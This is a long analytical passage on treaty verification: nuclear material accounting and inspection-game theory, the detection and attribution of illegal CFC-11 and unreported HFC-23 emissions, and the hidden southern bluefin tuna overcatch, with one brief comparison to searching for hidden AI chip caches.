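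The expected error is about 0.2 percent of the material at an enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. One percent is quite good for industrial chemistry, but the amount it represents grows with the size of the plant. If a plant processes 400 kg of plutonium a year, the error is 4 kg, so a loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, is two standard deviations. At Japan's Rokkasho plant, which has a design capacity of about 8,000 kg a year, the error would be 80 kg, and by the simple formula a loss of 8 kg a year would take 400 years to detect. More frequent accounting helps, but Frey, Bakel and colleagues, in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, say that the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss at such plants is low even with the most optimistic methods in use. This is one reason the agency also relies on cameras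 and seals.

A diverter at a large plant might not need to falsify anything. It could take the material, record the shortfall truthfully, and let the inspectors attribute it to measurement error. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). If the shortfall began to look suspicious, the operator could claim to have discarded more material as waste, which works as long as nobody checks the waste. The agency's quantity goal covers the loss of one significant quantity within a single accounting period, so a slower diversion can fall below it. To catch this, inspectors also add up MUF over several periods, but that brings back the problem of systematic error.

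### When to inspect

Inspectors also have to decide when to inspect. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them with high probability and as soon as possible. Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, study a sequential version of this contest, in which the violator tries to maximize the time between the start of a violation and its detection.

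Choosing inspection dates at random finds violations sooner than spacing them evenly only if the violator has to fix its starting date in advance. Suppose inspectors count everything on 31 December and can make one more visit during the year. If they always come at the end of June, a violator who starts on 1 January or 1 July has six months before it is found. If they choose the date at random and the violator can't wait to see when they come, the best random schedule cuts the average delay to 12/*e* months, or about 4.4. But a violator who can wait for the inspectors to leave can either start on 1 January and have until the visit, or start just after the visit and have the rest of the year. These two periods add up to twelve months, so at least one of them must average six or more. Against such a violator, inspectors can do no better than to space their visits evenly, and keeping the delay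 to one month takes eleven visits besides the annual count.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, looks at a violator who may cheat several times. An inspector has a few inspections to spread over a larger number of periods and catches only a violation that happens during an inspection. Once that happens the game ends, on the assumption that a known violator will face much tighter surveillance. Suppose there are twelve months, each successful violation is worth 1, and being caught costs 1. With no inspections, the violator gains 12. By von Stengel's formula, one inspection reduces its expected gain to 5.1, two to 2.8 and four to about 1. The first inspection does so much because it threatens all the later violations as well as the current one.

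The inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, a number a real inspector wouldn't know. Even four inspections don't deter cheating, because it remains slightly profitable. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule, the other side in von Stengel's model complies for as long as any inspections remain. But the other side also counts the visits, so if an inspectorate uses up its annual budget by October, the other side knows it won't be inspected in November.

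### Searching for hidden sites

Some violations take place at sites that nobody has declared. Suppose there are *N* places where a state could hide something, *K* of them really do hide it, and inspectors visit places at random. Each visit misses with probability 1 − *K*/*N*, so the chance that *n* visits all miss is

(1 − *K*/*N*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*nK*/*N*)

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site, this has to be 0.05. That requires *nK*/*N* to equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, and so

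*n* ≈ 3*N*/*K*

If 10 of 1,000 warehouses hold hidden stores, inspectors need about 300 random visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they never visit the same warehouse twice, they need 259, according to the IAEA's sampling formula, *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*K*)), where *N* is the number of warehouses and *K* the number with hidden stores. At 50 visits a year, that still takes more than five years. If only one warehouse holds a hidden store, inspectors would have to visit 950, nearly all of them. The same calculation would apply to a search for a few large caches of hidden AI chips.

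Spreading a violation over more places makes it easier to find by sampling but harder to recognise. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and a thief wants 8 kg. If the thief empties eight containers, inspectors have to open 313 to have a 95 percent chance of finding an empty one, which they will recognise at a glance. If the thief instead takes a tenth of the contents of eighty containers, inspectors need to check only 37 for the same chance of finding one, but they need an instrument that reliably detects a 10 percent shortfall.

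The rule also assumes that the hidden sites are on the inspectors' list. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's earlier system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. All the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failures, though some could have gone undetected. Inspectors looking for secret sites depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, and governments choose what to share. A tip that narrows 1,000 candidate sites to 20 reduces the search for a single site from 950 visits to 19, which no plausible increase in the inspection budget could match.

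### Delays that better statistics wouldn't remove

Some of the delay in detection comes from slow reporting. Global carbon data come out about a year late, and researchers later revise the figures for earlier years, so a gap can shrink or grow long after they first noticed it.

Confidentiality adds to the delay. Under the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs. These arrangements must still let inspectors do their job, but the two sides have to negotiate them first. Findings can also stay secret after an investigation ends, as when the commission for southern bluefin tuna kept a review of suspicious market data confidential.

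In other cases the instruments are in the wrong place or don't exist. Scientists could trace the illegal CFC-11 partly because they had monitoring stations downwind of the source, and only some of the world's industrial regions have such stations. The additional protocol provides for sampling air, water and soil across wide areas to look for secret nuclear work, but the IAEA may not ask for access until its governing board has approved the method and it has consulted the state concerned.

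Finally, someone has to make the accusation, and experts have reasons to delay. Baker notes that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under the additional protocol, where doing so is politically easier, than under the older agreements. This suggests that inspectors had been holding back for reasons other than a lack of suspicion. An expert who wrongly accuses a government may lose its cooperation and perhaps a career, while one who waits another year for more data will rarely be blamed for what happens in the meantime. If the panel works by consensus, the accused state's own expert may also have to agree. In the formula, this caution means a higher *z*. Experts who wait for three standard errors instead of two will take 36 years instead of 16 to report an excess of 2.5 tonnes a year, and the violator will have made 90 extra tonnes instead of 40.

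## The ozone treaty: illegal CFC-11 was stopped, the HFC-23 gap was not

The scientists who discovered the illegal CFC-11 also worked slowly. In 2016 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), told two American conferences that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than before, and asked whether changes in air circulation might be the reason. In May 2018 his team reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. By then the extra emissions had lasted about five years.

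Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol ended production in developed countries from 1996 and in developing countries from 2010. It limits production and consumption but not emissions, because old foam goes on leaking for decades. The gas that has been produced but hasn't yet escaped is called the *bank*. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, put the bank at 900,000 to 2.3 million tonnes in 2018. The world emitted about 54,000 tonnes a year in the decade to 2012, supposedly almost all of it from the bank. Nobody knew the true rate of leakage, so emissions from new production could easily be mistaken for leakage from old foam.

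### How concentrations become emissions

NOAA and a second network, AGAGE, measure CFC-11 at remote stations where the air is well mixed. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys a small share of the gas each year, so with no emissions at all the concentration would fall by about 2 percent a year. In practice it falls more slowly, and the shortfall shows how much the world is emitting:

emissions = yearly change in the total + (total ÷ lifetime)

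Emissions of CFC-11 rose by about 14,000 tonnes a year, from 66,000 between 2002 and 2012 to 80,000 between 2014 and 2018. These figures can be estimated from its concentration in the atmosphere, because CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 52 years and one part per trillion (ppt) of it, spread evenly through the atmosphere, weighs about 24,000 tonnes. In the first period the concentration averaged roughly 246 ppt, so sunlight destroyed about 114,000 tonnes a year (246 × 24,000 ÷ 52). The concentration fell by only 2.0 ppt a year, or 48,000 tonnes, so emissions replaced the other 66,000. In the second period the concentration was around 230 ppt and fell by 1.1 ppt a year. Sunlight therefore destroyed about 106,000 tonnes a year while the total fell by 26,000, and emissions replaced the other 80,000.

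Both totals are too high, partly because there is less CFC-11 at high altitude than this sketch assumes. Montzka's team used a fuller model and found emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, which was 13,000 ± 5,000 more than the 2002–2012 average. The increase is much more certain than the totals. The lifetime could be anything from 43 to 67 years, and in the sketch this moves the later total between 56,000 and 102,000 tonnes. But the same mistake affects both periods, so the increase only moves between 13,000 and 16,000. (The drawback is that a comparison with earlier years can't reveal illegal production that was already under way in those years.)

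An increase in calculated emissions doesn't prove that anyone was making CFC-11, because the concentration would also have fallen more slowly if air had been rising more slowly into the layer where sunlight destroys the gas. But the difference between the hemispheres grew, as one would expect from a new source in the north. Northern air had 1.8 ppt more CFC-11 than southern air in 2012 and 2.9 ppt more in 2014–2017. Volcanoes were not the source, since the oldest air trapped in polar snow contains no measurable CFC-11. Faster leakage from the old bank looked unlikely too.

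Ruling out these alternatives probably accounts for much of the delay. Under the detection-time formula, an excess of 13,000 tonnes would take only two to three years to detect, given the error of 10,000 tonnes that Chipperfield and colleagues report for 2018 emissions. AGAGE's separate measurements later confirmed the increase, though they showed it to be closer to 10,000 tonnes a year.

### How two island stations located a source

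Measurements of well-mixed air can show the world total of CFC-11 but can't locate a factory. To find a source, scientists need stations close enough to industry to catch its plumes. Two such stations lie across the sea from China, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Their instruments usually measure background air, but the CFC-11 reading jumps when the wind has crossed an industrial region. At Gosan, the jumps were steady from 2008 to 2012, grew from 2013 to 2017, and then shrank. At stations in Europe and North America, they stayed level or declined.

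Scientists turn these readings into a map of emissions using a method called *atmospheric inversion*. They run a weather model backwards from the station, tracking thousands of imaginary particles to see where the air was near the ground over the previous days. From this they calculate how much each place's emissions would raise a given reading.

Suppose only two provinces are upwind of the station. On Monday the air has crossed only the first, and in the model every 1,000 tonnes a year emitted there adds 2 ppt to the station's reading. The station measures 6 ppt above background, so the first province emits 3,000 tonnes a year. On Tuesday the air has crossed both provinces. Each 1,000 tonnes from the first now adds 1 ppt, and each 1,000 tonnes from the second adds 2 ppt. The station measures 7 ppt above background. The first province's 3,000 tonnes account for 3 ppt, so the other 4 ppt must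 come from the second, which emits 2,000 tonnes a year.

A real inversion has hundreds of places, thousands of readings and errors in all of them. Many different maps fit the readings about equally well, so the scientists start from a rough guess, such as emissions spread evenly over land, and look for the map that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (reading − predicted reading)² / *r*² + Σ (emission − guess)² / *s*²

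Here *r* is the typical error in predicting a reading and *s* is how far off the guess for each place might be. The first part favours maps that match the measurements, and the second favours maps that stay near the guess. If the wind seldom carries air from a province to the station, changing that province's emissions hardly affects the first part, so the estimate stays close to the guess. Scientists therefore report results only for areas that the stations cover well.

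In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol published results from four such models. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Later runs with a starting guess based on population instead of land area gave similar answers, so the guess wasn't driving the results.

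Researchers could not trace the rest of the increase to a particular place. The Gosan and Hateruma stations cover eastern China, the Korean peninsula and western Japan, but not the rest of China, and few other regions have stations of this kind. Chipperfield and colleagues put eastern China's share of the increase at 60 ± 40 percent, so eastern China could have been responsible for nearly all of it.

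Investigators on the ground were faster. In July 2018, two months after Montzka's paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. Traders told its investigators that the banned gas was cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam. The stations couldn't identify individual companies, but they could measure how much gas was escaping in total, which EIA had no reliable way to do.

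### China's response and the recovery

China's environment ministry began a national inspection campaign in August 2018, nine months before Rigby's team traced the gas. The ministry said inspectors visited more than a thousand firms that year and found two illegal production sites, in Henan and Liaoning, with about 30 tonnes of CFC-11. It also put supervisors in plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. It said illegal production existed but was small.

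Thirty tonnes is tiny beside an increase of 7,000 tonnes a year, and a later court case suggests that the inspectors missed a lot. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang convicted a maker of foam ingredients that had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 between 2017 and 2019. The court fined the company 700,000 yuan and jailed its head for ten months. This one company had bought 28 times as much as the 2018 campaign found at the two sites, and it kept buying during the campaign.

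Still, CFC-11 emissions then fell steeply. Global emissions were 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018, and eastern China's annual emissions fell by 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 average, to slightly below their level before the increase. Of the three lags, detection took a little over five years and attribution one more, while the response began before attribution was complete.

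A return to the level of 2008–2012 does not quite prove that illegal production ended. Chipperfield and colleagues say that emissions in 2019 were still 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes above the expected leakage from the pre-2010 bank. The range is wide because nobody knows the leakage rate, and most of the excess may be an error in the inventory of old foam.

The same choice of baseline explains why estimates of the total unexpected emissions differ so much. Up to 2019, they come to 120,000 tonnes if emissions would otherwise have continued on their 2002–2012 trend, and 440,000 tonnes if they would have followed the inventory of the bank. New foam in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more, which will leak over the coming decades.

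The extra emissions up to 2019 delay the ozone layer's global recovery by between 0.4 and 1.3 years, and the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by up to about 3 years. Had total emissions stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year, the chlorine that destroys ozone would have returned to its 1980 level about 7 years late at middle latitudes and about 20 years late over the poles. The damage built up slowly enough for a six-year delay in responding to be tolerable.

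### What stopped the CFC-11

Part of the evidence suggests that some producers cut back on CFC-11 before the publicity of 2018 and the inspections that followed. Factories that make CFC-11 usually also produce some CFC-12, and they let some of their carbon tetrachloride escape. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12 fell suddenly around 2016, and those of carbon tetrachloride fell around 2017. In those years China closed many small chemical works in a wide campaign against polluting factories, which may have caught CFC-11 producers by accident. However, the dates are accurate only to within a year or so, and global CFC-11 emissions were still about 70,000 tonnes in 2018.

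The sharp fall in 2019 fits publicity and enforcement much better. Their effects can't be separated, because the inspections started three months after the first paper and would be very unlikely to have started without it. A foam maker who read about the affair in the summer of 2018 could also have stopped buying CFC-11 without being inspected.

Cheaper substitutes are the least convincing explanation for why firms stopped using CFC-11. The main legal alternative, HCFC-141b, was under a tightening limit. Developing countries had to freeze their use of such chemicals in 2013 and cut it by 10 percent in 2015, which should have raised the price of HCFC-141b. This may well be why some firms went back to CFC-11, since the increase began in the year of the freeze. But the limit was still tightening in 2019, so it can't easily explain why they stopped. Other substitutes, such as cyclopentane, were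 available all along and would have made it easier for firms to comply once the risk of being caught had grown.

### HFC-23, the by-product

The second discrepancy concerns HFC-23, a by-product that most producers don't want. It forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Between 1 and 4 percent of the output turns into HFC-23 instead. HFC-23 doesn't harm the ozone layer, but tonne for tonne it warms the climate about 14,800 times as much as carbon dioxide. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, states must destroy the HFC-23 from such factories "to the extent practicable". The duty began in 2020, or later for states that ratified later.

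The world made 15 percent more HCFC-22 in 2023 than in 2019, although the treaty is meant to phase it out. This is legal because the treaty exempts *feedstock*, meaning a chemical that a factory uses up entirely in making another one. A state's calculated production excludes feedstock, on the reasoning that a molecule which becomes Teflon never reaches the ozone layer. Feedstock accounted for 83 percent of the HCFC-22 made in 2023. The limit is working as written for other uses, where production has roughly halved in developing countries since 2012 and has almost ended in developed ones.

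The exemption also allows more emissions than its reasoning suggests. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), written by experts who advise the treaty's members, assumes that 3.6 percent of feedstock escapes, or about 35,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2024. Producing HCFC-22 also creates HFC-23, whatever the HCFC-22 is used for. Perhaps another 100 to 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23 form each year when factories turn HCFC-22 into the ingredients of Teflon, and the reporting requirement doesn't cover that step. The parties were due to deal with feedstock in November 2025 but postponed the decision, according to the IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations.

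### A gap of about 10,000 tonnes a year

From 1995 to 2014, measured emissions of HFC-23 agreed well with reported ones. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, put the average difference at 700 tonnes a year. For part of that time, a United Nations scheme paid factories, mostly in China, to destroy the gas and verified that they did. The European Union, the main market for the resulting carbon credits, stopped accepting them in 2013. From 2015, a few developing countries reported destroying much more HFC-23 than before, with the increase eventually exceeding 15,000 tonnes a year. Measured emissions rose, although destruction on that scale should have cut them sharply. The gap between measured and reported emissions reached about 15,000 tonnes, which NRDC's *Countries Discuss the HFC-23 Blind Spot and More*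 (2024) equates to 222 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The measured total is hard to dispute because HFC-23 survives for over two centuries, so almost all emissions stay in the air long enough to be measured. One part per trillion (ppt) of HFC-23 in the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. The concentration rose by 0.97 ppt from 2022 to 2023, or about 12,000 tonnes, and natural destruction removed about 2,000 more, so the world must have emitted about 14,000 tonnes. The full calculation gives 14,200 ± 700 tonnes.

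In September 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel updated the comparison. HFC-23 emissions were still about 14,000 tonnes in 2024, but states had reported only 1,003 tonnes from the factories that the treaty covers. The panel then added every other source it could think of, including fire extinguishers, very cold freezers, chip factories and leaks from waste acid, which brought the total to only 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. It estimates that known sources cannot account for around 10,000 tonnes, equivalent to nearly 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

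The regional measurements for 2023 show where some of the difference lies.

| Area | Measured emissions (tonnes) | Reported emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 0 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | about 20 (for 2022) |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | 0.04 (all of Japan) |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
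| World | 14,200 ± 700 | 959 |

The European and Australian reports went to the UN climate convention and cover more kinds of sources than the others, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Eastern China's excess makes up about 40 percent of the global gap. South Korea, Japan and several European countries also emit more than they report, but the amounts are small. Only Australia reported clearly more than scientists measured.

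More than half of the world's HFC-23 comes from places that no regional estimate covers. Montzka and colleagues have no such estimates after 2019 for India, Russia, the United States, Mexico or Argentina, nor for the parts of China that the Gosan station doesn't reach. India has reported zero emissions every year since 2021, from five plants in the years when it gave a plant count. Those reports may be accurate, but no station is positioned to check them.

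The remaining explanations are that factories are destroying less HFC-23 than they report, or that a large unidentified source happened to appear just as reported destruction rose. The first seems more likely. States reported that their factories generated about 24,400 tonnes in 2023 and released 959, or 4 percent. If all the unexplained emissions came from these factories, they actually released about half. Factories are certainly destroying HFC-23 on a large scale, because emissions would otherwise be much higher.

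Plant operators can underreport HFC-23 emissions without lying. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel gives the example of an operator who tests the main vent four times a year. If the incinerator is running on all four days, the operator finds no HFC-23 and reports none, even if the vent releases the gas when the incinerator is down for repairs. Other operators may record amounts too small for their instruments to detect as zero, or never test the hydrochloric acid that leaves the plant with traces of HFC-23 dissolved in it. If none of this acid were treated, it could release about 700 tonnes of HFC-23 a year worldwide. The panel says that only inspections at individual plants, by operators or national authorities, could establish what is happening.

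### What the parties did in November 2026

The parties have known about the problem for years. At their meeting in November 2025, HFC-23 took up more time in the negotiating groups than any other subject, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. The parties asked for more analysis and invited states to explain how they calculate their emissions. Four parties sent further information: China, the European Union, Peru and Russia.

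A year later, the treaty's parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that they adopted a decision encouraging states to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements and asking the scientific panel for further analysis. The Secretariat's summary includes no requirement that states allow factory inspections or correct their figures.

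The parties also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have none, especially in the global South. Everyone acknowledged that this mattered, and the talks covered money, data-sharing and liability. But the parties couldn't agree on issues such as the arrangements for host countries, and took no decision. A potential host might reasonably hesitate, since a station would measure the host's own emissions and its neighbours' as well as everyone else's.

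A third item concerned import and export licences, data reporting and illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) describes two draft decisions from the summer. The African states' draft asked for a study of tools against smuggling and shared licensing software that customs offices could use. The draft from Canada, Australia, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland partly repeated earlier decisions that states had forgotten or applied unevenly. Both asked the Secretariat for a checklist of what a good licensing system should contain. The parties failed to agree on a text, even on voluntary tools, and postponed the subject until 2027.

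Better evidence may arrive before then. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page schedules the next full review of the evidence for 31 December 2026, with the Executive Summary due to go to the Secretariat in September. The full review had not appeared by early December. The figures of about 14,000 tonnes for recent years already come from this assessment, so it is unlikely to make the gap disappear.

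### Why one gap closed and the other stayed open

Slow detection doesn't explain the difference, because the two cases look much alike until the last row.

| | CFC-11 | HFC-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained emissions begin | 2013 | 2015 |
| Scientists publish the excess | 2018 | 2018–2020 |
| Scientists trace part of it to eastern China | 2019 | 2022 |
| Outcome | Back to earlier levels in 2019 | About 10,000 tonnes a year still unexplained |

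The HFC-23 plants were also no harder to find. Illegal CFC-11 came from hidden workshops and went to small foam makers scattered across China, whereas HFC-23 comes from large licensed factories, and China reports emissions from just 23 of them. An inspectorate could put a continuous meter on every vent for a tiny fraction of what the factories earn.

The rules were much clearer for CFC-11 than for HFC-23. After 2010, practically any new production of CFC-11 for foam was a violation, so an unexplained rise in emissions strongly suggested that someone was breaking the treaty. Making HFC-23 as a by-product of HCFC-22 is legal, and states only have to destroy it as far as "practicable". The fund that helps developing countries comply takes this to mean emissions of about 0.1 percent of HCFC-22 output, but the measured figure for the world is 1.1 percent. A government can blame the difference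 on equipment failures, sources outside the treaty or factories in other countries.

The incentives also differed. A foam maker who gave up CFC-11 could buy another chemical and stay in business. Burning HFC-23 costs money and, now that the carbon credits are gone, usually earns the factory nothing, so an operator saves a little each day the incinerator is off. Because that saving recurs, a single round of inspections wouldn't remove the incentive.

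Fear of embarrassment may also partly explain why the parties prefer asking for more analysis, though this is a guess about motives. In the CFC-11 case, the Chinese government could treat the culprits as criminals who had deceived it, and prosecute them. If inspectors found that licensed factories were venting thousands of tonnes of HFC-23, the government would also have to admit that its own reports to the treaty were wrong by a factor of six or more. The same guess would apply to any government in that position.

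The treaty's institutions aren't designed to make countries account for the gap. The Ozone Secretariat describes the problem as a "continuing discrepancy" between two kinds of data and names no country. The technical panel goes a little further and asks whether the reported data are complete, but its terms of reference forbid it to judge national policies. Neither can send inspectors, and no investigator has given the panels a list of factories like the one EIA produced in 2018.

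HFC-23 emissions have fallen from their peak of 17,000 tonnes in 2018 and 2019. Eastern China accounts for about 80 percent of the fall, possibly because factories there were preparing for the Kigali rules. But eastern China's emissions stopped falling after 2021, and the world total has been flat since 2022.

China has so far responded with a new accounting standard, which its environment ministry issued in December 2025 and which requires all HCFC-22 factories to calculate and report their HFC-23 emissions in the same way. It took effect on 1 March 2026, so the first figures under it should reach the Secretariat in 2027. If China's reported emissions then rise from about 900 tonnes to several thousand, careless measurement was probably a large part of the problem. If they stay near 900 tonnes while measurements at Gosan still indicate 5,000, the other parties will find it harder to keep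 treating the gap as a data problem.

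## Southern bluefin tuna: false catch reports under a fixed quota

Tuna-fishing governments also treated a large gap as a data problem, for about fifteen years. Southern bluefin tuna is a slow-maturing fish that lives across the southern oceans, spawns only in the waters south of Java, and is sold mostly in Japan as sashimi. After decades of heavy fishing, Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed national quotas from 1985. The limit began to constrain Japan's longliners, ships that each set thousands of baited hooks at a time, only when the three countries cut the total by about half for the 1989 season. In 1993 they set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), and Japan's quota stayed close to 6,065 tonnes a year until 2006.

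Much of the public account comes from *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008). Polacheck and Davies both worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Australia was one side in the dispute.

### Fifteen years of suspicion

Scientists raised the possibility of unreported catches in the early 1990s, soon after the quota began to limit catches. In December 1996, observers on a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners in a prime fishing area that Japan's government had closed. They identified 40 as Japanese and several as Korean (Korea was not yet a member of the commission), and could not identify the rest. A single flight over one area couldn't show how much the ships were catching or how often they came. Japan added some rules for its fleet, but the commission took no substantial steps to improve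 monitoring.

The commission's scientists agreed that the true catch was now a major uncertainty, but they could not agree on a figure to replace the official one. Some stock assessments therefore allowed for extra catch, while others used the reported figures. In the late 1990s, someone pointed out that Japanese markets seemed to be selling more southern bluefin than all the members' quotas combined. The scientific committee requested an analysis, but its authors withdrew it because of doubts about the market data.

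The issue came up again in 2005, when the Australian tuna industry produced further evidence and the Australian government commissioned its own study of auction records. Members refused even to accept Australia's scientific paper as a formal meeting document. But Australia and Japan agreed to set up an independent review, which reported in 2006 that the excess catch was real and very large.

Random measurement error can't explain such a long detection lag. The unreported catch averaged about 11,000 tonnes a year. Even if the market estimates had a typical error of 6,000 tonnes, as much as Japan's whole quota, the detection-time formula gives a lag of about fourteen months. Systematic error was harder to rule out, because nobody knew what share of the fish bypassed the auctions. Scientists also generally believed that Japanese logbooks were accurate, and independent monitoring needed the consent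 of all the members, including those under suspicion.

### Checking the catch against the fish market

A captain can hide fish by leaving them out of the ship's logbook, but selling the fish creates a second record, made by people who have no particular reason to protect the captain. Japan had more than 14 wholesale markets that auctioned southern bluefin, the largest being Tsukiji in Tokyo, and many of them published the amounts sold. If sales exceeded reported catches and imports combined, someone had caught the difference without reporting it.

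Turning sales into catches was not straightforward, as Polacheck and Davies explain.

| Complication | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Some tuna goes straight to buyers such as supermarket chains | Auction records miss part of the catch |
| Some fish pass through more than one market | Adding up the markets counts them twice |
| The auctions include imports, for example from Korea and Taiwan | Other fleets' fish can be mistaken for Japan's |
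| The auctions include frozen fish from Australian farms | Farmed fish can be mistaken for longline catch |
| Frozen tuna can stay in storage for years | Sales appear in a later year than the catch |

Suppose that auctions record 10,000 tonnes in a year. If 1,000 of those tonnes were repeat sales of fish already counted at another market and 3,000 were imported or farmed, the domestic fleet sold 6,000 tonnes at auction. If the fleet sold another 20 percent of its catch outside the auctions, its full catch was 7,500 tonnes. If it sold 40 percent outside them, the catch was 10,000 tonnes. The excess over a reported catch of 6,000 tonnes is therefore 1,500 or 4,000 tonnes, and we can't tell which from the auction records because they don't include direct sales.

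The real panel also could not agree on such details and gave two sets of estimates. The commission's scientists then assigned the sales to fishing years, assuming that about 70 percent of each year's catch was sold in the first year afterwards and 30 percent in the second. The two versions differ from year to year, but both give a very large total. Polacheck and Davies estimated the unreported catch between 1985 and 2005 at about 178,000 tonnes. They estimated that catches from 1994 to 2005, after the commission was established, exceeded the agreed national quotas by about 133,000 tonnes.

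The timing fits the incentive. From 1984 to 1988, when the quota did not constrain Japan's longliners, the estimated excess was between −3 and 7 percent of Japan's reported catch. From 1990 it was more than 100 percent overall, and more than 200 percent in some years. But this pattern also depends on the assumption about direct sales. If fishers sold more of their catch directly than the panel assumed, there was a substantial excess through most of the 1980s as well, and the quota can't have been the only motive. (Polacheck and Davies suggest tax as another.)

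Nobody outside the process can check these calculations because the commission's rules keep the review confidential. The published figures come from reports of the commission's meetings.

### Who caught the fish

The review established that the fish existed, but according to the New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries' *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*, it "could not determine where the catch came from". Japan did not accept the review's findings. Australia's fisheries minister, Eric Abetz, was less careful, describing the review in the trade magazine World Fishing as confirming a Japanese overcatch of up to 178,000 tonnes, worth $6–8 billion.

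The commission's scientists work on the assumption that Japanese longliners took a significant share of the 178,000 tonnes, as Polacheck and Davies make clear. This is reasonable, because nobody had reported much fishing in the main grounds by ships from outside the commission's membership, Japan admitted a large excess for 2005, and Japanese industry figures later acknowledged unreported catches. But none of this shows how large Japan's share was.

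Japan appeared to report its catch scrupulously until 2005. The figures are in *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* (2006), which Japan submitted to the commission (CCSBT).

| Season | Japan's limit (tonnes) | Reported catch (tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6,065 | 6,027 | −38 |
| 2001 | 6,421 | 6,647 | +226 |
| 2002 | 6,065 | 6,192 | +127 |
| 2003 | 5,839 | 5,770 | −69 |
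| 2004 | 6,007 | 5,982 | −25 |
| 2005 | 6,065 | 7,855 | +1,790 |

Japan even deducted the 226 tonnes from its 2003 limit and the 127 tonnes from its 2004 limit. In a Reuters report carried by the NZ Herald in October 2006, a Fisheries Agency official said the overfishing was mainly due to sloppy record-keeping and that Japan may have "overfished a bit" in other years too. Sloppy records could explain some errors, but they seem unlikely to have produced totals so close to the limit five years running if the fleet was catching twice as much.

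The old system gave each ship a reason to under-report. Ships periodically reported their catches to the Fisheries Agency, which closed the season when the reported total reached the quota, so a captain who reported less kept the season open longer for everybody. About 200 Japanese ships fished for southern bluefin each year. If they had taken the whole excess from 1994 to 2005, each would have caught about 55 unreported tonnes a year on top of the 30 or so it reported. Together they would have nearly tripled Japan's catch, although no single ship's excess could have threatened the stock.

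Observers on board might not have exposed this. Polacheck and Davies compared logbooks with observers' records from Australian waters, New Zealand waters and the high seas, and found no sign that ships were substantially understating how many southern bluefin they caught per hook. The logbooks seem to have been fairly accurate for the fishing that observers could see.

The hidden fishing may have happened elsewhere. The official southern bluefin season covered at most 36 percent of the days on which the registered ships could have fished, so they had plenty of time to fish outside it. Reported fishing also grew sharply after 1989 in part of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan had never formally closed to tuna longlining. Ships there reported catching few southern bluefin, but the area had once produced large catches. Southern bluefin are difficult to tell from bigeye tuna once both have been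 gilled, gutted and frozen, so a captain could have logged southern bluefin as bigeye. Polacheck and Davies calculated that the fishing reported in that area was enough to account for all or much of the missing catch, though this shows only that the explanation is possible.

### The Australian tuna farms

Before the October 2006 meeting, Japan and Australia accused each other of exceeding their limits, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Tuna conservation commission meets*. Australian boats net young tuna and transfer them to farms to fatten before sale. The quota applies to the weight of the fish at capture. Farmers can count the fish fairly well, but they estimate the weight by weighing a sample.

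A second review, run in parallel with the market review, found that this estimate could be wrong because the fish may gain or lose weight between capture and weighing, or because the sample may not represent the whole catch. If the sampled fish were 10 percent lighter than average, a reported catch of 5,265 tonnes, Australia's full quota, would mean an actual catch of 5,850 tonnes. The review was inconclusive, and Australia promised further research.

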